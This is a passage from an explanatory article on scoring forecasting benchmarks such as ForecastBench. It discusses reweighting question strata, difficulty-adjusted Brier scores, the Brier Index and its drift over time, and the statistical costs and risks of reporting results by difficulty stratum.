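|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.205 | 0.080 |
| 90% | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.011 |

A tax lawyer who expects half of the questions to be hard has a strong reason to prefer model B. For someone who asks almost only easy questions, the models have nearly the same average error. Fixing the weights of easy and hard questions in advance also avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

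Averaging like this works for Brier scores because each question contributes separately, but not for AUROC or skill scores, which depend on how questions compare with one another or with an overall base rate.

Reweighting also magnifies the noise in small strata. Each hard question in the example must count nine times as much as an easy one to represent a half-and-half mix. The 95% interval for model A's score of 0.205 is then about ±0.03, twice as wide as it would be on a test of 500 easy and 500 hard questions.

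Reweighting sometimes changes very little. Dominus checked whether the human experts in ForecastBench had benefited from an unusual mix of market questions, since a smaller share of their questions were nearly settled than in the full benchmark. Adjusting for this moved their average lead over the market price from 0.0173 to 0.0179, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in the lead.

### Difficulty-adjusted scores

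ForecastBench needs another method because its forecasters often answer different questions. *An IRT forecasting model* states the underlying problem: a forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events that person chose to forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the benchmark's solution, a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of each question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the definition, which amounts to

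adjusted score = squared error − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. For questions generated from data series, a statistical model estimates one effect for each forecaster and one for each question. The forecast does not affect the difficulty subtracted from its score, so the adjusted score is still proper. If two models answer the same questions, the difficulty cancels in the paired difference between their scores.

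Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the average adjusted score into a percentage. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define this Brier Index as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The index is not quite strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues call it that. On a single question it equals 100% minus the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes 70% expects a higher score from saying 100%. This incentive is negligible over hundreds of questions.

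The adjustment allows otherwise impossible comparisons. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute warned that the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

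Dominus found that the published index also changes when the forecasts do not. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their average lead over the market stayed the same. The average difficulty in the formula had risen by 36.9% as more questions resolved. Someone comparing index values from different dates could mistake the drop for a decline in skill.

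The adjustment also doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. When the market's squared error on a question was 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.07 higher. Subtracting the full 0.1 therefore makes typical forecasters look better than they should if they faced harder questions.

Easy questions still dilute the adjusted score. If the market gives an event a 98% chance and it happens, the market's squared error is 0.0004, so even a perfect forecast can beat the market by only 0.0004. If half of the market questions are nearly settled, the average understates a forecaster's advantage on the uncertain ones. Reporting separate scores for each range of market prices would show that advantage in full.

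### The costs of separate strata

Splitting a test makes each result noisier. Measuring accuracy near 50% to within five percentage points either way takes about 385 questions per stratum, so four strata need more than 1,500, far more than many tests contain. ConfidenceBench has 50 questions of each type, so for accuracy near 50%, a single run has a margin of about 14 points.

Estimates of difficulty are noisy as well. If ten reference models each have a 90% chance of getting a question right, independently of one another, all ten will succeed about 35% of the time. The question will then look as easy as one that each model has a 99% chance of getting right. More reference models help, but less than their number suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes.

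Difficulty strata also become outdated as models improve. TrickMe, a 2019 set of trivia questions that people wrote to fool computers, is no longer hard. Sung and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time after seeing only 60% of the clues. GRACE dates from the period of GPT-4o, so its early clues may no longer be hard for current models. Developers can update the difficulty estimates with newer reference models, but they should keep the old strata to compare results over time.

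The most serious risk is that a developer chooses strata that make the model look better than it is. Suppose the developer of model A divides the 1,000 questions into two halves and calls the 100 hard questions plus 400 easy ones "the difficult half". Accuracy in that half is 87%, and model A's skill rises from −0.67 to 0.21. The report looks stratified, but mixing easy questions into the difficult half has hidden the model's poor result on the hard ones. Publishing the sorting rule before the test makes this harder, and publishing the model's confidence and the outcome for every question lets other people sort the results differently.
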